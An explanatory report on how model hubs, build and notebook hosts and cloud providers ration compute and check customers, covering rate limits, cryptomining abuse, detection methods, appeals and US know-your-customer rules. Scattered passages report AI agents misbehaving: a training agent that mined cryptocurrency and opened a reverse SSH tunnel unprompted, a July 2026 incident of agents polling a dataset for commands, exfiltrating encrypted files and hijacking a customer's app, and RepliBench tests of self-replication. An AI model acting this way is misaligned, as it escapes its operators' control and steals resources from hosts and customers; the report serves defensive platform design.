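Hugging Face still dates these limits to September 2025, but it has since changed the Academia Hub plan, which originally allowed 2,500 API calls and 12,000 file requests. The company warns that the anonymous and free limits may change depending on the health of the platform.

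Hugging Face sets its highest limits for file requests because it has optimised its systems to serve them. An anonymous client can make ten file requests a second on average, and a member of an organisation with the highest limits can make almost 1,700. A request for a small settings file counts the same as one for many gigabytes of model weights. Polli and colleagues' draft also allows quotas in bytes, which would more closely reflect the resources a download uses.

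Web pages have the lowest limits because Hugging Face expects people to be reading them. Few people open 100 pages in five minutes, so this quota slows agents that crawl the site, even if the Hub doesn't recognise them as agents. It also pushes agents towards the API, which has higher limits and uses fewer resources per request.

### Docker Hub's pull and abuse limits

Docker has two separate limits. The first covers pulls, which are downloads of container images. Clients that have not signed in get 100 pulls every six hours per network address, and free personal accounts get 200. Paying customers have no pull limit, though Docker may slow them down or charge extra for excessive use.

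The second is an abuse limit that covers all requests to Docker Hub, including those for web pages. It applies to each IP address regardless of what the customer pays. Docker adjusts the limit with load and gives only a rough figure of thousands of requests per minute.

Separate limits let Docker charge for heavy use without allowing paying customers to put unlimited load on its servers. The responses also differ, so users can tell which limit they have reached. The error for too many pulls includes a suggestion to sign in and upgrade, whereas the abuse limit returns a plain 429, which gives honest users very little information about what they did wrong.

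An agent can use up the pull limit with ordinary work. Suppose it is trying to fix a program and tests each attempt in a new sandbox that has to download the same image again. At one attempt every three minutes, it would use 100 pulls in five hours. Keeping a local copy of the image would avoid the repeated downloads, but the agent's developer has to set that up.

With a six-hour window, a client that has not signed in can also mistakenly use its whole allowance in the first few minutes. Neither it nor anyone else at its address who has not signed in can then pull anything for almost six hours. Polli and colleagues recommend combining a long window with a short one to prevent such bursts. Docker's abuse limit restricts bursts only loosely, because it allows far more requests per minute than the pull limit allows pulls in six hours.

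### What to count by

A platform has to decide which requests to count as coming from the same client, and that decision determines who else loses access when one client sends too many.

Platforms usually count requests from visitors who have not logged in by network address. DigitalOcean says its catalogue of AI models also does this, allowing each address 5,000 requests an hour plus a small allowance for bursts. But mobile and home internet providers often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address, usually without their knowledge, because the older kind of address, IPv4, has run short. If 1,000 customers sharing an address used Hugging Face without logging in, each would get three file requests per five minutes.

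Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, measured how often websites on Cloudflare's network rate-limit IP addresses shared by many users. Websites limited these addresses three times as often as others, although bots made up a smaller share of the traffic from shared addresses on average (7%, against 13.1%). Sharing is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, where internet providers received fewer addresses. Applying the same limit to every address therefore affects people in poorer countries most.

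Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise shared addresses from the variety of clients and destinations behind them, and it was right 98% of the time. A hub could use a similar classifier to give shared addresses a higher limit. It could also encourage people to log in, since Hugging Face says that failing to send an access token is the main reason users reach its limits. But in *Too Many Requests Error When Accessing Hugging Face API Without Authentication*, Mikhail says that his company's tests send no token for security reasons, and asks how to avoid the limit without one.

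Newer IPv6 addresses create the opposite problem, because one customer may have billions of them. Docker therefore counts all the addresses in a /64 block as one client. This works if each customer has their own block, but some cloud machines share one. In *How does the hub handles http error 429?*, a user of a rented cloud machine had requests refused by both Hugging Face and Docker Hub, and inferred that both were blocking a whole range of addresses. Hugging Face doesn't document how it counts IPv6 addresses.

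Docker helps users by sending a header that names the address or account whose requests it is counting. Signing in helps with the pull limit, but Docker warns that signed-in customers of build services such as CircleCI can still reach the abuse limit, because the service may fetch images for many customers from one address.

Counting requests by access token separates people who share an IP address, which is why GitLab can count by token or browser session. However, if each token had its own quota, a user could get more requests by creating more tokens, so a hub should normally count requests from all of an account's tokens together. Even then, requests made with a stolen token count against its owner's quota, and the owner's own requests may be refused as a result.

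An unexpected refusal can at least alert the owner that a token has been stolen. Docker lets customers download a report that lists the number of pulls each hour, the name of the access token and the IP addresses that used it. An owner who finds an unfamiliar address can revoke only that token. Few people will read such a report regularly, so the platform would do better to notify the owner when a token's use changes sharply.

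Counting requests by organisation caps a company's total use. According to its *rate limits*, the AI host Modular counts every request from an organisation towards one budget and sets further limits for each model. One employee's runaway agent could therefore use up the budget and stop all their colleagues' work. Hugging Face instead gives each member of an organisation a separate quota. One member's agent can't use up a colleague's quota, but a Team organisation with 50 members can make a million file requests per window.

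Creating extra accounts is easier than getting extra payment methods. Modular allows 60 requests a minute after sign-up and 180 once the organisation adds a payment method. A platform could go further and apply one limit to all the accounts that use the same card. Requiring a card would be unfair to students and others who have no suitable one, and a shared limit would be unfair to departments that share a card, so adding a card works better as a way to earn a higher limit than as a condition of access.

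Agents would be easier to manage if they had their own accounts. In June, Hugging Face (2026) introduced service accounts for its Enterprise customers. These accounts belong to the organisation and are for automated access. If a company ran its agents under such an account, the Hub could slow or suspend them without interrupting any employee's work. Free users also run agents, so they need the same option.

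A platform could reasonably count logged-in requests by account and anonymous requests by IP address. Accounts that share an organisation or payment card would also have a higher combined limit. The platform would still need a generous limit on all requests from each address to protect its servers from a flood of traffic.

### Two examples of traffic below the limits

Hugging Face's agent labels give a rough idea of how many requests ordinary agents make. Hugging Face reports 39,500 distinct Claude Code users, who had made 48.6 million requests in about two months by early June 2026. They averaged about 1,230 requests each, or about 20 a day.

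A free user can make 5,000 file requests every five minutes, or 1.44 million a day. The average Claude Code user's requests over the two months would fit within one five-minute quota if they were all for files, but would slightly exceed the five-minute quota of 1,000 if they were all API calls.

Some users make far more requests than the average, but even they may be well below the limits. Suppose 1% of the users made half of all the requests. Each of them would have made about 61,500 requests, or 1,000 a day, which is between three and four per window if spread evenly. They would reach a limit only in bursts, for example when a script downloads a dataset of tens of thousands of small files.

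In the second example, the July intrusion, a script on the compromised workers checked a public dataset for commands every five seconds, according to OpenAI. Each worker therefore made 60 requests per five-minute window. If all 41 workers had polled at once, they would have made 2,460 requests in that window, fewer than the 3,000 file requests that Hugging Face allows a single anonymous address.

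This calculation assumes that all the workers shared one counter, that each check took one file request, and that Hugging Face applied its public limits to its own machines. It leaves out the results the script uploaded. If each check had taken two requests, the total would have been 4,920, over the anonymous limit but just under the free-account limit. If each worker had had its own counter, none would have come close to either limit. The 41 workers may never have all been active at the same time.

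The agents' other activity was no busier, at about 14 actions per window in the reconstruction that Schneier quotes. Lower quotas would not have helped much, because they would also have blocked ordinary users. To stop one worker from polling every five seconds, Hugging Face would have needed a limit below 60 file requests per window, which a user can exceed by downloading one dataset. The regular timing was more unusual than the volume, although monitoring tools and build systems also check files at fixed intervals.

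Spreading requests over many clients can keep each client under its quota, just as sending them slowly can. If 1,000 addresses each stayed within Hugging Face's limit for anonymous users, they could together make three million file requests in five minutes. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list for network operators says rate limiting is not effective against requests from different address ranges, but makes sense for resource-intensive operations such as search.

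Quotas protect capacity from a single careless client. An agent that repeats a failed API call ten times a second would use up a free user's quota in 100 seconds, and the Hub would refuse its calls for the remaining 200 seconds of the five-minute window. Quotas also let platforms charge their heaviest users, and both Hugging Face and Docker sell higher limits. But exceeding a quota is weak evidence of an attack, because the cause is more likely to be a badly written script, and attackers may stay within their quotas.

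### Limits on writes

A platform can get more protection by limiting the actions that cost it most or do the most harm. On a hub these are mainly writes, such as uploading a dataset, creating a repository or posting a comment. People and well-behaved agents write far less often than they read, so a low limit on writes would inconvenience few of them.

Hugging Face limits new repositories, commits (saved changes to a repository) and comments, but does not publish the figures because they change often. An agent can therefore discover a limit only by reaching it. It would help honest developers if Hugging Face published at least a rough figure, as Docker does for its abuse limit, and reported the remaining quota in headers.

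An upload limit for each repository might have interfered with the July control script. If each of the 41 workers had uploaded a result once a minute, the shared dataset would have received 205 uploads in five minutes. Few legitimate datasets change that often. A limit of 50 uploads every five minutes would then have disrupted the script and given staff a reason to investigate. OpenAI does not report how often the workers uploaded results, so they might not have reached this limit.

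A limit on writes would not have prevented the break-in, which needed only one malicious dataset, or stopped all the theft. OpenAI describes agents that encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Five small uploads are normal on a model hub. To guard against a harmful upload that is the first of its kind, the hub has to examine the content or isolate the machine that processes it.

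Storage caps limit the total amount an account can write. According to Hugging Face's *Storage limits*, free accounts get 100 GB of private storage, and public storage is on a "best-effort" basis. Such a cap prevents use of the hub as a free backup service, but it is far too large to affect an attacker who is stealing passwords.

### Limits on jobs, new accounts and spending

On a compute host, the number of requests is a poor measure of how much compute a customer uses, because one short request can start a job that occupies a GPU for days. The average number of jobs running at once equals the rate at which they start multiplied by their average duration. If a customer's agent starts 60 jobs an hour and each runs for two hours, 120 will be running at any time, although one request a minute would not exceed any of the quotas above.

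The host should therefore limit concurrent jobs directly. With a cap of ten, the agent could use at most 240 job-hours a day, however many requests it sent. The host could queue further jobs instead of refusing them, so that the agent would have no reason to keep trying. Researchers who compare hundreds of model settings at once would need a higher cap, which the host could grant to established customers. Polli and colleagues' draft includes concurrent requests as a unit, so a server could report a similar limit on its API in the same headers.

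New accounts need lower limits because a platform knows nothing about them yet. The lower limits should apply to writes and computing time, while downloads could stay at the normal level so that a student can still fetch a model on their first day. The platform could raise the limits after some weeks of ordinary use or after a first payment. This would slow down anyone who registers accounts in bulk, but not an agent with a stolen token, which would have the same limits as the token's owner.

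Spending limits protect the customer as well as the platform. Under pay-as-you-go billing, an agent's mistake can keep adding charges after it uses up the amount included in a plan. Hugging Face charges the customer's payment method for extra private storage at a base price of $18 per terabyte per month. An agent that saved a 500 GB copy of a model every hour would add 12 TB in a day, which would cost $216 a month until someone deleted the files.

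Computing time can become expensive much faster. If an agent left eight GPUs running at $4 an hour each, the bill would grow by $768 a day. A $200 cap would stop the job after a little over six hours. The cap would also limit the loss if a thief used the customer's token to run jobs.

If a cap covers the whole account, one faulty experiment could take a customer's product offline. Customers should be able to set a separate cap for each agent or service account, and the platform should warn them well before it stops anything. The platform should also require a person to approve any increase, since an agent trying to finish its task might otherwise raise the cap itself.

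## Abuse of free compute at notebook and build hosts

Free computing time attracted cryptocurrency miners years before it attracted AI agents. Mining means running long calculations in return for new coins, and it is most profitable when someone else pays for the machines. Miners targeted notebook hosts. They also targeted build hosts, which compile and test a project's code whenever a developer changes it, because many give each account free minutes every month.

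Hosts discouraged miners mainly by making accounts harder to get and offering less free compute time, and both measures also limit agents. Their methods for detecting mining are less useful against agents, because an agent working on a host's machine looks much like a developer.

### PurpleUrchin

The PurpleUrchin campaign came to light in October 2022, after a tool at the security company Sysdig flagged suspicious behaviour in a single container image on Docker Hub, whose publisher had an odd user name. Sysdig investigated and found more than 130 images, as well as accounts on several hosts, with over 30 on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku (which runs customers' web applications) and 900 on the build host Buddy (Morin, 2022, *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*).

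The security company Palo Alto Networks then collected more than 250 GB of the group's containers and access logs. Its research team, Unit 42, reported in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* that the group had opened more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku. The activity went back to August 2019. At the peak, in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. At that rate, it would have taken about a week to open all the accounts that Unit 42 counted outside Heroku, so either the peak was short or the data misses many accounts.

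Each account used little compute. GitHub gave free accounts 2,000 minutes (about 33 hours) a month on Actions, its build service. Researchers connected the accounts only after comparing them across several services and finding the same images and wallets. A host that judged each account separately would have seen thousands of light users. Hugging Face and OpenAI likewise identified the July 2026 agents through a hostname and a storage account that appeared in both companies' investigations.

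The miners earned far less than they cost the hosts. Morin estimates that earning $137 would have used about $103,000 of GitHub's computing time, at $15 per account per month. That is almost 7,000 accounts for a month, each earning about two cents. The web host Netlify found a similar imbalance in a campaign that peaked in late 2024 and involved about 3,200 email addresses. The wallets had collected around $6,500 since 2021, while the computing may have cost the affected hosts $20,000 to $30,000 in each active month.

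With margins like these, even a small cost per account can make mining unprofitable. The same isn't true of stealing data or attacking another company, because an agent may need only one account to do it.

### What the hosts changed

Several hosts had acted before PurpleUrchin became public. *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms*, a 2021 article in The Record, names ten affected services. Microsoft had stopped giving open-source projects free time on its Azure build service. Miners had caused long queues for other users at Sourcehut, a small build host, and both Sourcehut and Travis CI planned to end free builds.

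GitLab kept its free builds, but from 17 May 2021 it required new free users to enter a valid credit or debit card before using its machines (GitLab, 2021). It checked the card with a one-dollar authorisation and did not collect the money. People who ran builds on their own machines did not need a card. Two months later, GitLab also extended its quotas of build minutes to new public projects.

Some of GitLab's other fixes apply directly to agents. GitLab made sure that blocking a user could end their running jobs and would keep their scheduled jobs from starting. Presumably, blocking an account had not always stopped its jobs. A host that suspends an agent's owner needs to check both running and scheduled jobs, or a job the agent scheduled could still start after the suspension.

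The card check didn't work for long. GitLab's internal proposal *Add Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse by storing non-identifying credit card* reports that mining had begun to rise again by the following quarter. It proposed storing card details that did not identify the holder, so that staff could recognise accounts opened with the same card. A card check makes abuse more expensive, but it doesn't prove who the customer is. Unit 42 believes that PurpleUrchin used fake or stolen cards for some accounts, and found unpaid bills of up to $190.

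Heroku ended its free plans in November 2022. When it announced the change, it said its teams were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of those plans. Its cheapest plan for running an application then cost $7 a month, about 350 times what Morin's figures imply a miner earned from a free GitHub account. But charging doesn't keep every miner out. An engineer at the build host CodeShip told The Record that some miners paid its small fees, which were much lower than Amazon's, and ran the machines at full capacity.

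Volunteer-run hosts have less money and fewer staff to deal with abuse. The open-source community freedesktop.org lends build machines to its projects. Attackers tried to mine cryptocurrency on them in June 2022, then returned in March 2023 and compromised all of them. The community already had automated detection, and it then limited the machines to recognised projects, according to its notice, *Restrict runners to valid freedesktop projects only, v2*. This check would also work for agents because it depends on what the work is for, regardless of who typed the commands. However, a newcomer with a legitimate project must first persuade someone to recognise it.

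### Finding miners by wallet, processor use and traffic

A miner has to specify a wallet to receive the coins, and usually a mining pool, a group whose members share the work and the rewards. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robbery on DevOps*, searched GitHub repositories and build hosts' logs for wallet addresses and pool domains. They found 1,974 cases of mining on 11 mainstream build hosts and grouped them into 30 campaigns that mined 12 currencies. The longest job had lasted 33 months, and the miners together earned over $20,000 a month.

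A search like this should raise few false alarms, since most software doesn't need to contain a wallet address. But it works only if the host can read the address in the code or logs. Recognising mining from processor use alone is harder, because building a container image or running a large test suite also keeps a processor busy.

Li and colleagues therefore designed a defence, Cijitter, that works even when the host isn't certain a job is mining. It looks for the constant, rapid memory access typical of mining and adds delays to jobs that show it. Miners have to complete a series of tasks within time limits, so the delays reduce their income enough to make mining unprofitable. Ordinary builds still finish, and in the researchers' tests 94.3% of them took less than 10% longer.

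Delays would do little against a harmful agent. An agent copying private files still gets its reward if it finishes a few minutes late. But delays could be useful while staff investigate a suspicious job, because an honest customer delayed by mistake would lose some time but not their work.

Other researchers have looked for mining in processor event counts or network traffic. The classifier in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) uses hardware performance counters, which record low-level events inside the processor. It is meant to recognise mining of any cryptocurrency, and the paper reports accurate results on users' machines.

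Feng, Li and Sisodia (2022) point out that earlier methods of detecting mining from network traffic could hardly distinguish mining by a machine's user from mining by an intruder. A network using those methods had to allow all mining or block all of it. A free host can block all of it, because its rules ban mining whoever starts it. But to punish someone as well, the host has to know whether the customer, a thief with the customer's token or the customer's agent was responsible.

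A model hub can also scan its applications for other kinds of malicious code, but scans find it in very few of them. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) scanned 972,546 public AI applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope and found 27 with backdoors, which are hidden code that gives an outsider access. Some of these had been there for over a year.

At that rate, a detector that caught all 27 but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other applications would raise about 970 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. A hub could use such a detector to choose which applications staff should examine, but not to suspend them automatically.

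### Rules and secrecy at notebook hosts

On Colab, Google prohibits cryptocurrency mining, torrents, denial-of-service attacks and connections to remote proxies. Marimo's June 2026 rules for its notebook host, molab, are similar, and also prohibit reselling computing time and creating deepfakes. Both companies define their rules by activity, so the rules apply equally to people, scripts and agents.

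Colab also limits how long anyone can use a machine. Free notebooks can run for at most 12 hours, and Google ends idle sessions. Subscribers to the Pro+ plan can run code continuously for up to 24 hours if they have enough paid compute units. If they run out of units, the rules for free users apply until they buy more.

An idle limit is a reasonable way to reclaim machines from people who have left their desks, but it does less to ration agents, since an agent with a long task may never be idle. The 12-hour maximum still applies, and so would a monthly quota. But quotas can run out quickly during legitimate work. GitLab's free allowance in 2021 was 400 build minutes, so an agent that started a ten-minute build after each attempted fix would use it up in 40 attempts. An agent could make that many attempts in a day, while a person might take weeks.

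Google does not publish Colab's current usage limits, idle timeouts or available GPU types, partly because they change over time. It also keeps its detection methods secret to avoid helping abusers. Secret detection methods mainly affect people whom Google wrongly flags, while unpublished limits affect every honest user, including agents that could otherwise plan their work around them.

Google could tell an agent how much time it has left without revealing how it detects abuse. The agent could then save its results before the machine shuts down, or choose a smaller job. Without that information, it may lose several hours of work and start again, which uses more free compute.

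### Mining by an agent in training

In at least one case, a cloud firewall detected an agent that had started mining cryptocurrency without being asked. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training the agent, called ROME, by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The team describes the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025).

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some was probing the internal network. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

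The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The model's logs showed it starting the commands that led to the traffic. Neither the mining nor the probing was part of any task.

The agent had used some of the team's GPUs for mining. In what the paper calls the most striking case, it had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer send commands back in. A firewall that checks only incoming connections would not stop such a tunnel, so hosts have good reason to monitor outgoing traffic too.

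Egress monitoring worked here because the firewall flagged traffic that a training server should not have been sending, whether or not an agent was involved. The alerts alone did not explain the cause, though, and the activity recurred after the first ones. The paper does not report how many times the agent mined or how much it earned.

Only the agent's logs showed who was responsible, and on most platforms those logs belong to the customer. A host that sees similar traffic should therefore send the customer the exact times and destinations. The customer can compare these with the logs, as the ROME team did, to find the run responsible.

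After their agent started secretly mining cryptocurrency, researchers created training tasks with hidden security risks and examples of how to complete them safely. They also tightened the model's restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). A host can't retrain a customer's agent, but it can restrict what the agent's machine connects to.

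### Why agents are harder to recognise than miners

Cryptomining detectors still work on agents that mine, but most agents do other work, which lacks the regular features that make mining recognisable.

| Sign | Miner | Agent doing permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Processor use | High and steady for as long as the host allows | Often in bursts, but steady during a training run |
| Programs | The same mining program each time | Package installers, tests and newly written scripts |
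| Outgoing traffic | Regular contact with a pool or relay | Code hosts, package sites, AI models and whatever else the task needs |
| Fixed details | A wallet to receive the coins | None |
| Accounts | Often many, with little other use | Usually the owner's existing account |

A developer would produce much the same pattern as the agent. An agent that has begun to do harm may also differ from a permitted one in only a few commands, so a host can't write a single description that fits all harmful agents, as it can for miners.

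A better approach, as with the Modal relay in July, is to compare each machine's activity with its stated purpose or past behaviour. A project that has only ever compiled a small library has no obvious reason to open a tunnel or scan its host's internal network. This method is less useful for a new account or a general-purpose notebook, because the host has little to compare the activity with.

Hosts could also restrict outgoing traffic from free accounts. Gu and colleagues found that Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope all let applications connect to any destination through the standard web ports. Restricting traffic to those ports achieves little, because so many services accept connections on them. A host could instead limit free accounts to a list of common package sites, code hosts and model hubs, and add other destinations on request.

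Limiting outbound connections to a list of approved sites would inconvenience a student who needs data from a university's website. It also wouldn't stop an agent from sending stolen files through a site on the list, as the July agents did with public datasets on Hugging Face. But it would block direct connections to most mining pools and private tunnels, and the host wouldn't have to decide whether the user was a person.

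### Hosts that now invite agents

Google invites agents to use Colab through its connector and its command-line version. According to Mew, a user of the connector can watch another company's agent work in the notebook and can take over at any point. Google names Claude Code and Codex among the agents that can use the command-line version. Colab also has its own built-in agent, which proposes a plan that the user can then tell it to run.

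In Google's example of the command-line version, an agent requests a GPU, trains a small language model, downloads the result, saves a log and shuts down the machine. A host would have trouble distinguishing this from a person running the same five commands. An agent that doesn't shut down its machine may keep a scarce GPU from other users until the machine reaches the idle limit.

Colab's terms make users responsible for much of this. Under the May 2024 version, users agree to the restrictions in Google's FAQ and are responsible for how they use code that Colab's AI suggests (Google, 2024). Those terms are older than the connector and the command-line version, but they let Google hold that users can't excuse a banned activity by saying that an agent did it.

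Free Colab prioritizes people who are programming in a notebook, but this rule is harder to apply to such jobs because, in the command-line example, the notebook is just a record that the agent saves after the job. Google could resolve this by giving agent sessions their own free quota. It would need to identify those sessions, and a label like the one in Hugging Face's command-line tool would identify most of the honest ones. As with other limits on labelled agents, the quota shouldn't be lower than the one for unlabelled scripts.

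### Wrongful suspension and appeals

An honest user can lose access because a training job resembles mining, because a thief used their account, or because their agent broke a rule without their knowledge. In the first case, the platform should restore the account and apologize. In the second, the user needs new credentials, and in the third, they need to find and fix the fault in the agent.

A warning gives users a chance to respond. In 2022 Colab showed one to a developer of deepfake software who tried to train a model. The message, quoted in TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes*, said that the code might be disallowed and that running it "may restrict your ability to use Colab in the future". If an agent is running the code, the warning may appear only in the agent's output, so the host should also email the account's owner.

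Google and marimo may act without warning, which is sometimes justified. A host has to immediately stop a machine that is attacking another company. But it can usually do this by pausing the machine or cutting its network connection, and decide later whether to close the account. Mining on a free account is less urgent. If it costs the host a few cents an hour, waiting a day for the customer's reply does less harm than wrongly banning them.

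Secrecy about detection makes an appeal difficult, because users can't dispute evidence they haven't seen. A host could still tell them which rule it thinks they broke, when, and which program or destination was involved. That would reveal little about the thresholds that trigger an alarm but give an agent's owner enough information to search the agent's logs.

The host also has to keep its own evidence. Colab deletes machines after they sit idle for a while, so the files and processes may be gone by the time a user appeals. Before shutting a machine down, a host could save the list of running programs and recent connections. It could also keep the customer's files for a couple of weeks. A staff member who did not make the original decision should then review the appeal.

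Requiring a payment card shuts some people out before they have run anything. In a GitLab forum discussion, *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS*, a user who was willing to register a card objected that the requirement was a high barrier for newcomers. GitLab told trial users who couldn't or wouldn't provide a card to contact its sales staff, which is awkward for a student who wants a few free minutes. A small allowance without a card, with no outgoing connections beyond the common package sites, would let such users start while giving miners very little to gain.

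## Customer identity checks at cloud and GPU providers

Asking for a payment card makes it more expensive to open accounts in bulk but reveals little about who is behind a tenant. Banks use know-your-customer checks to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for cloud providers, but the proposal appears to have stalled. The controls the department adopted in November 2026 cover only large amounts of computing power for companies from certain countries. An identity check can help a provider find the person responsible for an agent if the agent is using that person's account.

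### Whether an agent can become a customer

An agent can fill in a sign-up form, but the law treats the person or company using it as the customer. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if nobody reviews the terms. The Commerce Department's proposal likewise defines a customer as an individual or entity that contracts with the provider.

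When an agent signs up at its owner's request, the provider can check the owner's identity. An agent that has escaped its operator's control has nobody it can honestly name, so it would need a false identity or somebody else's account.

Newer payment systems make it easier for agents to buy services. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user sign a "mandate" that specifies what the agent may buy, which leaves evidence of who authorised the purchase. Coinbase's x402, launched in May 2025, can work without the buyer having an account with the seller. The server replies to a request with a price, and the client pays in a digital currency and repeats the request.

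Payment without an account makes sense for a single database lookup that costs a fraction of a cent. A GPU provider that accepted such payments would lose most of the identity evidence it normally gets at sign-up, but it could still sell short jobs this way if it blocked their outgoing connections.

### The January 2024 proposal

Foreign hackers often rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can trace the attacks. The servers also give them a domestic network address, and The Record notes that the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks. A presidential order in January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose customer identity checks, and another in October 2023 added reports on AI training.

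*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) sets out the resulting proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that handles export controls. The proposal covered US companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. It included free and trial offerings, so the rule would probably have applied to notebook hosts as well as GPU providers. A model hub that also ran customers' applications would probably have had to comply for that part of its business.

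Providers would have had to collect the same basic details from every new and existing customer:

- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the network addresses used to access or manage the account

Providers would have had to verify only foreign customers and foreign "beneficial owners", meaning people who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least a quarter of it. Each provider could have chosen its own combination of documents and other evidence, as long as this gave it a reasonable belief about who the person was. The bureau left out national identification numbers because it considered checking them too burdensome.

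A provider would also have needed a plan for customers it could not verify. It could have refused them an account or monitored them more closely while it kept trying to verify them. It would have had to offer redress to legitimate customers who failed the check, and keep its records for two years after an account was closed or last used.

Checking only foreign customers left a gap, because providers had to identify them from details the customers supplied themselves. An attacker who gave a plausible American name and address might have avoided verification. The bureau asked for comments on whether such details would be enough to distinguish foreign customers from American ones.

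The proposal would also have required providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities, and to identify that customer. A provider could not have avoided this duty by deliberately ignoring evidence, because the proposal defined "knowledge" to include awareness that a training run was highly probable.

The bureau left the technical definition of such a model for later. The October 2023 order had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations and conditions on the size of the computing cluster. An agent that rented a few GPUs to run an existing model would not have triggered a report, because only training had to be reported.

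### Later rules and bills

The consultation closed on 29 April 2024. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert tracker, still listed the proposal as "processing consultation" in April 2026. The AGORA tracker's entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists it as not enacted.

The rule has also lost part of its legal basis. According to a March 2026 presidential notice on govinfo, the US government's document site, a January 2025 order revoked the order behind the training reports. The notice still cites the 2021 order on identity checks, so the department could presumably finish the identity-check half of the rule.

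Since then, the US government has focused on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. For years, its export controls did not prevent this. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that in 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security decided its export rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud.

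A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for exporting certain chips to China, including that the recipient use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. In June, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

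The bureau then issued a binding rule, effective 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places also count.

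"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work between connected sites.

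Data centres must now investigate their customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership" by people in the listed countries (rule quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This know-your-customer duty mainly concerns where a company's owners are, and it would rarely affect a customer whose agent rents eight GPUs. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold could still change.

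India has had a broader requirement since 2022, when its national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres and cloud providers to keep validated names, addresses and contact numbers for all customers, both foreign and domestic. Providers must also record who owns a customer and why it is hiring the service, and keep the information for five years after the customer leaves. A provider could compare the stated purpose with what the rented machine does.

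### Tests of whether agents can obtain compute

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI agent would need to spread copies of itself without human help. Black, Stickland and colleagues divided these skills into getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), setting up the copy on another machine, and keeping it running. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five leading models on them.

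The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine on the hardest versions. Models could start machines at cloud providers, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer checks and to keep copies running reliably. The researchers concluded that none of the models then posed a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly.

These scores measure whether an agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 50% when *p* is only 6.7%. An agent that usually fails can therefore score high. The scores are still relevant to sign-up checks because an agent rejected by one provider can apply to another. Repeated attempts would be less useful if providers shared information about suspicious applications.

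By December 2025, two models had success rates above 60% on the institute's self-replication tests, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute still thought self-replication was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. But models have improved considerably since early 2025, so providers should not rely on them failing identity checks as they did then.

The July 2026 incident gives newer evidence from outside a benchmark. OpenAI saw none of its agents open a Hugging Face account, but they still obtained computing power by taking over a Modal customer's application. An agent that struggles to pass identity checks can therefore still get compute if it can find exposed services.

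### Sign-up evidence and sandbox controls

Cloud companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that they had no uniform set of sign-up information, but that they normally required an email address and a payment method. These and other common checks provide different kinds of evidence:

| Requirement | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Someone can read messages sent there | Who that is, since new addresses are often free |
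| Phone number | Someone can receive a code on that number | Whether they rented or borrowed the number |
| Payment card | A bank issued the card to someone | Whether that person approved the purchase |
| Advance deposit | Someone is willing to risk the money | Who paid, if the provider accepts anonymous payment |
| Company records | The business exists | Whether the applicant works there |
| Identity document with a live check | A particular person probably took part | Who uses the account afterwards |

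A GPU provider could ask for more proof of identity as a customer requests more computing power. It could offer a small allowance to anyone with an email address and require a payment card for long jobs or open internet access. It could check documents only for customers who want hundreds of GPUs or plan to rent machines to others.

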